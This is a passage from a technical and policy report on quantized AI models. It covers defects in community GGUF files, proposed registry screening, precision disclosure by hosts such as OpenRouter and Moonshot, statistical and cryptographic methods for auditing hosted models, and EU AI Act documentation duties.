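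Naming the calibration text is not enough for an exact rebuild either. Liu and Tsai recomputed one importance matrix from the same text with the same software release. None of its 186 entries exactly matched the published version, although they typically differed by only about 0.005%. Using the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A converter who wants others to verify a file has to publish the matrix itself.

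### Missing templates and tokenizer information

A GGUF file contains a model's weights and information about its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. It usually also has a chat template, which specifies how to format a conversation with the markers that the model saw in training. If the template or the tokenizer information is missing or wrong, a correctly quantized model can receive input that it was never trained to handle.

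Two of the 22 Hugging Face files had no template. Both were builds of DeepSeek's 6.7-billion-weight coding model that the volunteer TheBloke had published in 2023. When Patodiya ran them without a template on an NVIDIA graphics card, 87% and 94% of their answers ran to the length limit. The builds solved 6 and 4 of the 15 tasks.

Supplying a template barely helped, with scores of 5 and 6, so something else was also wrong. The files predate an April 2024 fix to the way llama.cpp splits text before turning it into tokens, and files that old don't specify which splitting rule to use. This may not fully explain the low scores, because the two files solved 13 and 15 tasks on an Apple computer with the same template and software version. The first version of the paper left the cause open, but suggested that the older files might interact badly with the NVIDIA code path.

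A registry could therefore test a file on one machine and miss a failure that users see on another. Template faults, however, are easy to find without running the model. *ggufdoctor*, a free checking tool, reads the template in a GGUF file and applies it to a fixed set of sample conversations. It reports missing or broken templates, markers missing from the model's vocabulary, and prompts that differ from those of the source model.

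Some files fail more visibly, so the user at least knows that something is wrong. Patodiya tried five community conversions of a 30-billion-weight model three days after its release. Four would not load because the software did not yet support the model's design, and the fifth could not be downloaded.

### A test before publication

Patodiya proposes that registries test each low-bit file before they publish it, in up to four steps:

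1. Compare the file's perplexity on Wikipedia text with that of the 16-bit build, if one exists, and flag the file if its perplexity is many times higher.
2. Run the 15 coding tasks. Publish the file if it solves at least nine and the perplexity check raised no flag.
3. Give a flagged file the 164-task test, unless its score is low enough to make it a suspect. Publish it if it solves 17 tasks, at which point the test can stop.
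4. Rebuild a suspect without calibration and compare the tensors. Then make a calibrated version at the same level and test that. If it fails too, withhold that level.

Generating answers to the 15 tasks takes about 30 seconds per file on one consumer graphics card, not counting the download. In the first version of the paper, times ranged from 12 seconds to 7 minutes, and the slowest files were mostly broken ones that did not stop generating text. Screening all 305 files would take a few hours. Steps 3 and 4 take longer, but few files would need them.

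The screen flagged all seven failures Patodiya reports. One of them, the Qwen q3_K_M build, is weaker evidence that the screen works, because Patodiya already knew about it and used it when choosing the tasks. Perplexity may be a useful second check. It often misses small losses, but it caught all five broken files that Patodiya measured. The cutoff still needs tuning on more models.

Patodiya designed the test to find files that don't work at all, and it would miss most lesser damage. The tasks are easy, and a model can fail six of them and still pass. In the first version of the census, a build counted as healthy if it kept 60% of the score of its high-precision version. The 4-bit file that Gauthier tested on the Aider benchmark kept about 75% of the original's score, so a build with a loss of that size would have counted as healthy.

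The screen covers only short Python problems, so it would not detect a build that had become much worse at long documents or languages other than English. It also has no harmful requests, so the builds in Kadadekar's study that kept their general quality but refused many fewer of them could well pass. A registry that displayed a "tested" badge would have to make clear what the test covered, or users might take the badge as a guarantee of quality or safety.

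The test can also withhold files for reasons unrelated to quantization. Of the 16 files in the census that would have needed step 3 and had full results, eight would be published and eight withheld. Seven of the withheld files were builds of DeepSeek's 1.3-billion-weight model, which scored poorly even at 16 bits. If the model is weak at these tasks, the test would block faithful copies of it. If every build shares a fault, withholding them would be right, but comparing them with one another would not reveal the fault.

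At least one developer already tests its conversions routinely. According to *gguf*, the documentation for IBM's system for converting its Granite models, every converted model must start and respond in llama.cpp. IBM is adding larger tests of features such as tool calling. It can also run three public benchmarks on each language model build after release, but the results go to internal dashboards, with access on request. The basic check would catch a file that does not load, but probably not one that gives fluent wrong answers. The benchmarks could catch the wrong answers, and users could see the scores if IBM published them.

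### What registries ask converters to state

Hugging Face gives converters a place to disclose most of what users need but requires little of it. In June 2026, its *Model Cards* said that converters "can" name the base model in the metadata. If they do, the site links the two models' pages so users can find all the quantized versions of a model. The field contains the name of the base model's repository, which does not identify a particular revision of the weights.

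The site infers whether a model is a quantized version, a fine-tune or something else unless the uploader specifies it, and the inference can be wrong. In *Update `base_model_relation` to `finetune`*, Aarsen, who works at Hugging Face, describes a fine-tuned model that the site listed as quantized because its repository included files in the ONNX format. Aarsen submitted a correction.

Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* goes further: it advises, but does not require, developers to put quantized versions in separate repositories, link them to the base model and "document performance differences". Uploaders can add benchmark scores in a standard format, and other users can propose scores for any model. Neither guide calls for disclosing the quantization recipe or the calibration text.

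Voluntary guidance has had limited success even with basic documentation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that only 67% of models on Hugging Face had a model card. Users also give too little feedback to replace testing. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) started with 2.67 million public repositories, removed the newest and smallest, and found that about 93% of the remaining 967,002 had fewer than two likes. The users of a broken file in one of these repositories, though perhaps few, would have little feedback to warn them.

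Ollama requires even less to publish a model: an account, a key that identifies the uploader, and a name. In its instructions, Ollama does not ask for the base model, the recipe or any test results. It does tell people who import original weights to "test the model" before sharing it, but this just means running it.

Converters can still volunteer information on their pages. The converter mannix states in *mannix/qwen2.5-coder:3b-iq2_xxs* that the build came from 32-bit weights, names the calibration file, and says that certain low-bit builds appear "only if passing tests". Mannix does not describe the tests or give scores, but the page provides more information than Ollama's official page for the same model line. By contrast, LM Studio's *Qwen2.5 Coder 3B Instruct GGUF* disclaims any warranty that the model will be error-free and makes users "solely responsible" for damage from using it.

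### Changes since the census

Ollama did not replace the broken files promptly. Patodiya found that five of them were still byte-for-byte identical in October 2026. The library pages still had no warning and did not state the recipe.

Ollama has changed how people convert models, but apparently for other reasons. In May 2026, before the census, Ollama's *Importing a Model* described a built-in command for quantizing to 8 bits or to two 4-bit formats. An older list in IBM's documentation also includes 3-bit formats, so Ollama seems to have dropped those from the command while keeping existing low-bit files in its library. By late November, Ollama no longer quantized GGUF models on import and told people to quantize them first with a tool such as llama.cpp's. That tool lets converters supply an importance matrix, but Ollama still does not ask whether they used one.

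Hugging Face does not appear to have introduced a requirement either. In November 2026, Wu and colleagues were still recommending that model cards for quantized models state the quantization method, the base model and the loss of quality, and that platforms add light automatic checks.

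## What customers of hosted models can learn about precision

Customers of a hosted model only send and receive text, so they can't measure the model file as someone who downloads it can. They have to trust what the host declares or try to infer the precision from the answers. Outside tests can often show that a hosted model behaves differently from a reference copy, but they can't reliably show that quantization is the reason, and they often miss quantization to 8 bits.

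Many customers have no practical alternative to a host. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) note in *Ventor-QTest* that, according to Moonshot's guide, running Kimi K2's FP8 weights with long inputs takes at least 16 data-centre GPUs.

Lower precision saves money, because the host can use fewer GPUs or serve more people with the same ones. Customers usually pay by the token, and they can't see when a token becomes cheaper to produce. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, also describe a more innocent motive: a busy host may send some requests to a less loaded version of the model. Either way, a researcher who tests a model through such a service may publish scores for the wrong build. (Whether an undisclosed change is also a deceptive practice is a legal question.)

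### OpenRouter's quantization field

OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes each request to one of several hosts offering the same model. Customers can restrict a request to certain precisions with a setting called `quantizations`, which OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* describes. If the setting contains only `fp8`, for example, OpenRouter uses only hosts listed at FP8. The permitted values in November 2026 were:

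| Type | Values |
| --- | --- |
| Integer | `int4`, `int8` |
| Floating point, 4 to 8 bits | `fp4`, `mxfp4`, `nvfp4`, `fp6`, `fp8`, `mxfp8` |
| Floating point, 16 or 32 bits | `fp16`, `bf16`, `fp32` |
| Not known | `unknown` |

In June, OpenRouter's *PublicEndpointQuantization* list didn't yet include `mxfp4`, `nvfp4` or `mxfp8`, so customers couldn't tell the two main 4-bit floating-point formats apart.

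If customers leave the setting out, OpenRouter chooses a host based on price, speed, reliability and whether the host's tool calls are well formed. It doesn't consider precision, so the same request could run at 16 bits one day and 4 bits the next.

The hosts supply the entries themselves. According to OpenRouter's *For providers*, each host publishes a machine-readable list of its models with prices, limits and a quantization value, which it leaves empty if the precision is "undeclared". Such hosts presumably appear to customers as `unknown`. OpenRouter runs automatic tests before it lists a new model, and it sends fewer tool-calling requests to hosts whose benchmark scores are more than two standard deviations below the median from roughly the first three weeks of testing. But it doesn't describe any check of the declared precision. If a host declared FP8 and ran the model at 4 bits, OpenRouter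 would probably notice only if the model's performance fell a lot.

The field is also too coarse for what customers need to know. It holds one value for the whole model, so a host can't use it to report 4-bit experts with 16-bit attention. It also can't be used to report a quantized KV cache, even though quantizing the cache alone can weaken a model's refusals. A host can't add a separate field for the cache, because OpenRouter rejects any listing with a field it doesn't recognise.

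A value such as `int4` also doesn't show whether the host lowered the model's precision. For most models it means that somebody did, but Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in INT4. A cautious customer who excluded all 4-bit hosts would exclude the ones running that model exactly as Moonshot published it.

### Moonshot's tests of hosts

Moonshot AI tests how hosted copies of its models behave, so it doesn't have to rely on what hosts declare. It began doing this in 2025, after users complained that Kimi K2 called tools less reliably on some services than on others. With its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the company sends the same 4,000 requests to each host and to its official service, and compares the results.

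The first is whether the model decides to call a tool on the same requests. Moonshot counts the requests on which both services call a tool (TP), those on which only the host does (FP) and those on which only the official service does (FN). It combines them into an F1 score:

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

The second is schema accuracy, the share of the host's tool calls whose contents fit the format that the tool requires.

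Models choose words partly at random, so even the official service doesn't fully agree with itself. In repeated runs it averaged 76% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 84% for an earlier model, K2 0905. Moonshot therefore treats F1 scores above 73% and 80% as acceptable, and publishes exact scores only for services that fall short. These are some of its results from November 15, 2025:

| Model | Service | F1 | Tool calls | Schema accuracy |
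| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K2 Thinking | Moonshot | Reference | 1,958 | 100% |
| K2 Thinking | Fireworks | 73% or more | 1,703 | 100% |
| K2 Thinking | Together | 73% or more | 1,893 | 84.6% |
| K2 Thinking | NovitaAI | 72.2% | 1,778 | 96.5% |
| K2 Thinking | Chutes | 68.1% | 3,657 | 83.1% |
| K2 0905 | Moonshot | Reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| K2 0905 | Together | 80% or more | 1,266 | 72.0% |
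| K2 0905 | Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| K2 0905 | Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

Only two services fell short for each model, but the threshold is fairly low. A service that called a tool on every one of the 4,000 requests would score about 66% for K2 Thinking, because the official service called one on nearly half of them. Chutes called a tool on nearly every request and scored 68%. A score above 73% shows rough agreement with the official service, and a moderately quantized copy could easily achieve that.

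A failing score doesn't show the cause either. Moonshot's advice to hosts, none of which concerns quantization, is to update their software, correct the identifiers of earlier tool calls in a conversation, and force the model's output into the required format.

In April 2026, Moonshot released a wider set of tests alongside Kimi K2.6. It explains in Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that many odd benchmark results had come from wrong sampling settings, but that it had then found other widespread differences between its own service and third parties. The new suite has six parts:

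| Test | What it is meant to catch |
| --- | --- |
| Settings check | Hosts that don't enforce the required temperature and similar settings |
| OCRBench | Basic faults in handling images, in about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro | Faults in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | KV cache bugs and quantization losses in long answers |
| Tool-call comparison | The faults covered by the 2025 test |
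| SWE-Bench | Faults in long coding tasks (Moonshot has not released this part) |

A host has to pass the settings check before it runs the benchmarks. Moonshot gives its official service's scores as targets for three of them: 91.0 on OCRBench, 78.8 on MMMU Pro and 98.4 on 32 runs of AIME, a mathematics competition.

AIME is the most relevant test for quantization because it requires long reasoning. If a host scored 90, Moonshot would still have to work out whether the weights, the cache or something else was responsible for the score. The full suite took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so it suits hosts better than ordinary customers. Moonshot promised a public leaderboard of hosts, but its announcement doesn't include scores for any host.

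### Faults that look like quantization

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how badly a model can perform with its original weights. An engineer ran Moonshot's 2025 test on K2 0905 using vLLM, the serving program. Moonshot's official service had produced 1,286 valid tool calls, and the vLLM copy produced 218. The engineer traced most of the gap to three faults:

- vLLM dropped a setting that makes the chat template mark the start of the model's turn. Without the marker, the model often just continued the conversation in plain text.
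- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, which the template didn't expect, so a fragment of code ended up in the prompt.
- The parser, which extracts tool calls from the model's text, accepted identifiers in only one format and threw away otherwise good calls.

After Moonshot corrected its template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007. The report also gives 971, but 1,007 matches Moonshot's own table. The F1 score reached 83.6%, almost the same as the average Moonshot got when it compared its official service with itself. Still, 318 calls were invalid, some because the model called tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with extra software that vLLM didn't have.

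A customer who saw only the first result might reasonably have suspected severe quantization. OpenRouter thinks people often make this mistake. In *Auto Exacto*, Oliva (2026) reports that the company has scored billions of tool calls and found that quantization alone had no measurable effect on their quality. Oliva mostly blames parsers, and mentions a host running a model at FP4 that did better than hosts running it at FP8.

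This evidence is useful, but OpenRouter sells access to these hosts, and Oliva gives no error rates by precision. An average over many models could also hide harm in particular cases, such as the few where Jang and colleagues found more agent errors at 4 bits.

OpenRouter also says it doesn't believe any of its hosts has ever lowered quality on purpose. Clark (2025) supports this in *Provider Variance* with benchmark results for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Hosts' scores differed widely six days after its release and much less a month later. That pattern fits early software faults better than deliberate quantization, which hosts would have had little reason to reverse. The pattern is less informative about small, lasting losses. Willison observed in August 2025 that even a customer who knows a host's quantization may not be able to predict how well the host's copy of the model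 works.

### Comparing answers with a reference copy

A customer with access to a trustworthy copy of the model can compare the two statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method that needs only the text of the answers. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to the reference copy, then checks whether answers resemble each other more within each group than between the groups. The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy:

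MMD = average k(p, p′) + average k(q, q′) − 2 × average k(p, q)

Here p and p′ are different reference answers to a prompt, q and q′ are different answers from the service, and k counts the positions where two answers have the same token. If the two copies behave identically, the statistic is zero on average.

Suppose each copy answers one prompt twice, in three words:

| | First answer | Second answer |
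| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | Paris is lovely | Paris is old |
| Service | Paris was old | Paris was grand |

The two reference answers match in two positions, and so do the two service answers. The four pairs of one reference answer and one service answer match in 1.25 positions on average. The statistic is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.25 = 1.5.

To see whether 1.5 could be chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the groups and recalculates. There are three ways to divide these four answers into pairs, which give 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The real division gives the highest value, but chance alone would produce that one time in three, so the tester needs more answers. Gao and colleagues used 20 to 25 prompts, with an average of 10 answers per prompt in each group. In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it typically caught a real change about three times in four. The changes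 included 8-bit and 4-bit quantization and watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in the text.

Gao and colleagues then compared 31 hosted Llama models from nine companies with Meta's weights in the summer of 2024, and flagged 11. They flagged a model only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The models and services have since changed, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

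The 11 failures weren't necessarily cases of quantization. Perplexity's service failed every test, but its answers varied less than the original model's, which could also result from different sampling settings. Conversely, Together.ai passed every test even though it was one of only two hosts that disclosed changes likely to affect answers, and the change it disclosed was quantization. The test may have missed it, or the models tested may not have been quantized. (Liang co-founded Together AI, as the paper discloses, but did this work at Stanford.)

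*DiFR* (2025) describes a related method that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The tester generates about 100 answers with the reference model, then ranks the service's answer among them by the probability the reference model gives each one. If the service's model matches the reference model, every rank is equally likely. This method takes fewer paid requests, but the tester has to run the reference model and read its probabilities.

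### Why quantized copies escape detection

Cai and colleagues tested the available checks specifically on quantized substitutes, mostly at 8 bits, and found that the text alone gave little away:

| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Train a classifier to recognise each version's writing | About 50% correct, no better than guessing |
| Ask the model for its size or precision | Less than 5% correct |
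| Model equality testing, smaller models | Power below 20% |
| Compare benchmark scores | Usually too close to tell apart |
| Compare answers word for word with randomness turned off | Never an exact match between commercial services and a local copy |

The same kind of classifier had been about 98% accurate at telling different models apart, but rounding to 8 bits changes a model's style too little for it to detect. The last check is too sensitive. Ordinary differences in hardware and software change some words in the output, so an honest host would fail it too.

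The low power of model equality testing conflicts with the median power of 77.4% that Gao and colleagues reported. Part of the gap is probably because their median covers several models and kinds of change, including some that are easier to detect than 8-bit rounding.

A host could also try to avoid detection by answering some requests with the full-precision model and others with the quantized copy. Cai and colleagues found that on larger models, where the test worked better, its power fell to about 5% when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized copy. At that power, the test flags a cheating host no more often than an honest one. A host could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the full-precision model.

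Token probabilities are much more revealing than text, because a small change in the weights shifts them even when the chosen word stays the same. But the host has to supply them, and of 11 services that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025, four gave no probabilities and two gave only the chosen token's. Probabilities also vary somewhat with hardware and software, so a tester has to allow for small differences.

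Newer tests detect more differences, which makes their results harder to interpret. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask a model for random numbers or strings, because each model's answers are skewed in their own way. When they compared hosts offering the same model, the test flagged 14 of 15 pairs as different, which they attribute to quantization and to the low-level programs that do the arithmetic. If nearly every pair of hosts differs, a customer can't treat a difference as evidence of cheating, or even of a worse model.

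Wu and colleagues at Tencent tried to connect such differences with performance. Their audit scores a service's average deviation from a trusted reference and, separately, its most extreme deviations in long outputs. Across seven hosted versions of DeepSeek models, neither score was strongly related to results on a science benchmark. Services with large extreme deviations got worse at command-line tasks as the amount of model output in those tasks grew, but seven services are too few to establish a general rule. Wu and colleagues say that their scores can't identify a level of quantization.

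### Proof from the host

A cooperative host can give much better evidence, for example through hardware attestation, which uses a sealed-off area of the processor called a trusted execution environment. The chip calculates and signs a digital fingerprint of the software and weights loaded there, and the customer compares it with the published fingerprint of the expected build. A quantized file would have a different fingerprint, so the host couldn't secretly load one. The customer has to trust the chip maker instead of the host, and somebody has to publish the correct fingerprints.

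The slowdown from this protection seems manageable. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or about 3%. With a single request the reduction was 15%, but hosts normally serve many customers at once.

Few customers of the largest companies can use attestation yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google offers protected virtual machines, but customers who call Gemini and other models through its Vertex AI service don't get attestation. Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such protection for their models.

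Cryptographic proofs are another option. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes TOPLOC, in which the host publishes a compact fingerprint of the model's internal signals for each answer. A checker can use it to detect a change of model, prompt or precision while allowing for ordinary variation between machines. Some proofs are still slow, such as those of zkLLM, which take up to 15 minutes each for models of up to 13 billion weights. But *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that added less than 1% to the host's running time for a Llama 2 model.

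Proof that a host ran the right model doesn't always reveal the model's precision. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes proofs for closed models, whose developers want to keep the design secret, so the proofs hide the number format along with the weights. A customer could confirm that the developer had not switched to a cheaper version since registering the model, but not whether the registered version was 4-bit or 16-bit.

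### What closed developers have said

Customers of closed models have no reference copy to test against. As *From Models to Services* notes, they can compare a service only with its own earlier answers. This comparison can show that something has changed but not what, so they depend on the developer to explain the cause.

In September 2025, after weeks of complaints that its Claude models had got worse, Anthropic published a detailed explanation, *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The company confirmed that three infrastructure bugs had degraded some answers in August and early September. It also said that it never reduces model quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. One bug was related to numerical precision. Anthropic had rewritten some code to fix a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, and the rewrite exposed a compiler fault that sometimes made the software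 choose the wrong words.

The users were right that quality had fallen. Anthropic's account doesn't support the suspicion that it had switched to a cheaper version to save money, but outsiders can't verify that account.

When OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% in June 2025, some users similarly suspected that it had quantized the model. The company replied that it had made its serving software more efficient and that o3 was exactly the same model. OpenAI clearly denied substituting another model, but it was less clear about precision, because it didn't state the number format before or after the change, and some companies would describe an FP8 build as the same model.

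## What European and American law requires

No rule in the European Union or the United States expressly requires anyone to publish how a quantized build performs. The EU's AI Act comes closest, but it mainly binds the original developer, most of the documents it requires go to regulators and business customers, and many open models are exempt. New laws in California and New York cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The law against deceptive practices applies to almost any company, but only when the company misleads its customers.

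### The rules as of December 2026

| Rule | Status | Whom it binds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Applicable since August 2, 2025, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 | Providers of general-purpose AI models |
| EU Code of Practice | In use, voluntary | Companies that signed it |
| European Commission guidelines | Published in July 2025, not binding | Nobody directly, but the Commission follows them in enforcement |
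| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 and later amended, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Large developers of models above 10²⁶ operations |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | Long in force | Most companies |

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The most significant change was a delay to the rules for many high-risk AI systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The documentation rules for models seem unchanged, since the official text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, consolidated as of July 27, 2026, marks no amendments.

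A week later the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce those rules. It also opened a complaints channel for businesses that build on other companies' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office expects to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail. Models that reached the EU market before August 2, 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

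No court or regulator appears to have ruled on a quantized model under any of these rules. The rules are fairly clear in their wording, but most conclusions about how they apply to quantization are still inferences.

### Who counts as a provider under the AI Act

The AI Act's rules for models apply to the "provider" of a "general-purpose AI model". The provider is whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it and wherever they are based. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

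The guidelines mention quantization, distillation and merging as techniques that make it hard to tell whether the result is a new model. The Commission treats everything the provider does after the main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. On this reading, Qwen's official FP8 build of Qwen3.8-27B is the same model as the 16-bit release. Any documentation that Alibaba must provide for the model has to cover the FP8 build too, but Alibaba doesn't need a separate set for it.

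A developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository remains its provider, so a registry doesn't become the provider just by storing the file. A host that serves another company's open model probably isn't the provider either, because it neither developed the model nor put it on the market first. This is an inference, since the Commission's examples don't cover that case. A registry or host that quantizes the model itself is modifying it, and the guidelines have a separate test for modifications.

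### When a converter becomes a provider

Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. The Commission's guidelines don't make this threshold a legal presumption, though people sometimes describe it as one. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

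The guidelines estimate the training computation of an ordinary large language model as:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per weight to process a token and four more to work out the corrections. Collecting calibration statistics requires only the first step, so its cost is about 2 × P × D. Consider a model with 27 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, and a converter who calibrates a quantized build on 51,200 tokens:

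| | Calculation | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original training | 6 × 27 billion × 15 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| One third of that | 2.4 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 | 8.1 × 10²³ |
| Calibration | 2 × 27 billion × 51,200 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ |

The calibration uses roughly a billionth of the original computation, so the converter would have to do nearly 300 million times as much to reach a third of it.

If a converter doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation went into the original model, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, it is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². Calibration uses about one 12-millionth of that. Quantization-aware training uses much more, but a third party would need to train this model on about 5 trillion tokens to reach a third of the computation used to train the original. Training at low precision wouldn't change the count,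 because the Commission counts operations equally at any precision.

So almost no converter will meet this criterion. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this as intended. It says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and that most developers should be able to build on existing models without heavy duties.

Computation is a poor measure of quantization's effects, though. The Commission chose this measure because modifying a model typically means training it on more data, and more training usually changes a model more. Quantization uses almost no computation but can still greatly weaken a model's refusals.

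*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, gave the Commission another option, which was to compare the behaviour of the original and modified models directly. A tester could compare their capabilities in different areas or their answers to individual questions, which would pick up answer flips. Easier measures, such as the amount of computation, would serve as substitutes once experiments had shown that they predict changes in behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for a "new" model because they regarded that as a legal and policy choice.

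The guidelines call for case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could still decide that a particular quantized build had significantly changed a model's systemic risk, regardless of how much computation was used. But the Commission would have to depart from its own criterion, and volunteers might fall outside the Act anyway, because it covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity".

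A converter who did become a provider would have to document only the modification. For a quantized build, that would plausibly mean the quantization method and the calibration data, which many converters now leave out.

### What the developer has to document

Article 53 requires technical documentation, which the AI Office and national authorities receive on request, and a separate set of documents for "downstream providers", the businesses that build AI systems on the model. A person who downloads a file to run at home is not a downstream provider and has no right to either set.

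*Annex XI* lists the minimum contents of the first set, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* lists those of the second. Both include the number of parameters (the model's weights) and the technical means needed to use the model, but neither mentions numerical precision.

The Code of Practice turns these lists into a questionnaire. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act, or show it in some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The questionnaire, the *Model Documentation Form*, specifies who receives each answer:

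| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names of the public versions covered | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier models it was made from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| File hash or service address, where available | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Required hardware and software | No | No | Yes |
| Computation needed to run the model | Yes | Yes | No |
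| Numerical precision | No field | No field | No field |
| Test scores for each build | No field | No field | No field |

A developer can use this form to disclose a build's precision indirectly. The list of versions might include a name ending in "FP8", although precision labels are often imprecise. The hardware field might list the memory the model needs, which a reader could use to estimate the bits per weight. The AI Office and national authorities also receive a description of the model's design, about 100 words long, where the developer could state the precision.

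The other fields help downstream providers less than they might. A file hash, or digital fingerprint, would let a customer confirm that they had the exact build the developer tested, but only the authorities receive it. The parameter count for a 27-billion-weight model reaches customers as "15B–50B". From that range, a 16 GB file could have anywhere from 2.6 to 8.5 bits per weight. (For open models this hardly matters, because the exact count is public.)

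The form has no field for test scores, although Article 53 requires the documentation for authorities to include the results of the model's evaluation. The form follows *Annex XI*, and the part of that annex that applies to every provider doesn't list evaluation results. Only providers of models with systemic risk must give detailed results. A provider of any other model could therefore complete every field without giving a score for any build. It is unclear whether that would satisfy Article 53, because the annex sets only a minimum.

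### Requests from downstream providers

Business customers can ask for more information than the form contains. Article 53 requires the documentation to give downstream providers a "good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Under the Code's *Transparency Chapter*, developers who sign must also answer requests for further information that a customer needs to gain that understanding or to comply with the Act. They must reply within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances, and they can protect trade secrets.

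A company that wants to use a developer's official FP8 build in a tool that summarises contracts could ask which build the published scores were measured on and whether the developer has tested the FP8 build on long documents. Both answers bear directly on the model's limitations, so the company has a good argument that the developer should supply them. Asking such questions is the most practical way to get information about quantization under current European law.

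The commitment probably doesn't oblige the developer to run new tests, because it is a commitment to provide information, and a developer who never measured the performance lost to quantization has none to provide. The developer could also reasonably reply that it knows nothing about a quantized version made by someone else. No authority has decided either point.

Developers must update a model's documentation when they release a new version, and they must keep the old documentation for ten years after the model's release. A new official quantized build could therefore require them to update the list of versions. The *Transparency Chapter* encourages developers to consider publishing the information, but doesn't require them to publish it.

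### The exemption for open-source models

Many models that people quantize are exempt from both sets of documents. Article 53 exempts a provider whose model has a free and open-source licence and whose weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless the model has systemic risk. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

The Commission doesn't count a licence as open-source if it allows only research use, or if it requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get an extra licence. Llama 3.1's licence requires this of companies with over 700 million monthly users, so Meta probably can't use the open-source exemption for that model.

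The model also has to be free. A developer loses the exemption if it offers the model only through its own paid service, but can keep it if it gives the weights away under a permissive licence and also sells optional services, such as a hosted version.

The Act's reasoning is that open models are already highly transparent. That is partly right for quantization, since anyone can inspect and test a public file. But users can't tell from the weights which build produced the developer's published scores, and few can afford the tests that would show what was lost in quantization.

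The exemption requires developers to publish some information about capabilities and limitations, along with any configuration needed for the intended uses. Under this requirement, a developer that recommends its own 4-bit build should arguably mention any serious performance loss it knows about. But the guidelines don't mention precision there, so a developer that left this out would probably keep the exemption.

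### Scores across versions of the most advanced models

Providers have many more obligations for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about four times the number in the 27-billion-weight example. The open-source exemption from documentation doesn't apply to these models.

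The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to send the AI Office a Model Report before release. Under the chapter, one model can have many versions, such as those with different fine-tuning, tools or safety measures. Quantized builds aren't among the examples, but the list isn't exhaustive, and risk assessments generally have to cover widely used versions. They would very likely have to cover a popular official 8-bit build.

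Under Measure 7.1, the developer describes every version on the market or in use, including how their safety measures and systemic risks differ. Under Measure 7.3, it supplies all test results relevant to those risks and explains how the scores compare across versions. It also provides at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

This is the closest current law comes to requiring scores for each build, but it has large gaps. The tests concern dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so they would rarely show how a quantized build performs on coding or long documents. Comparing versions also doesn't clearly require testing every one. The results go to the AI Office, and under Measure 10.2 the public receives at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

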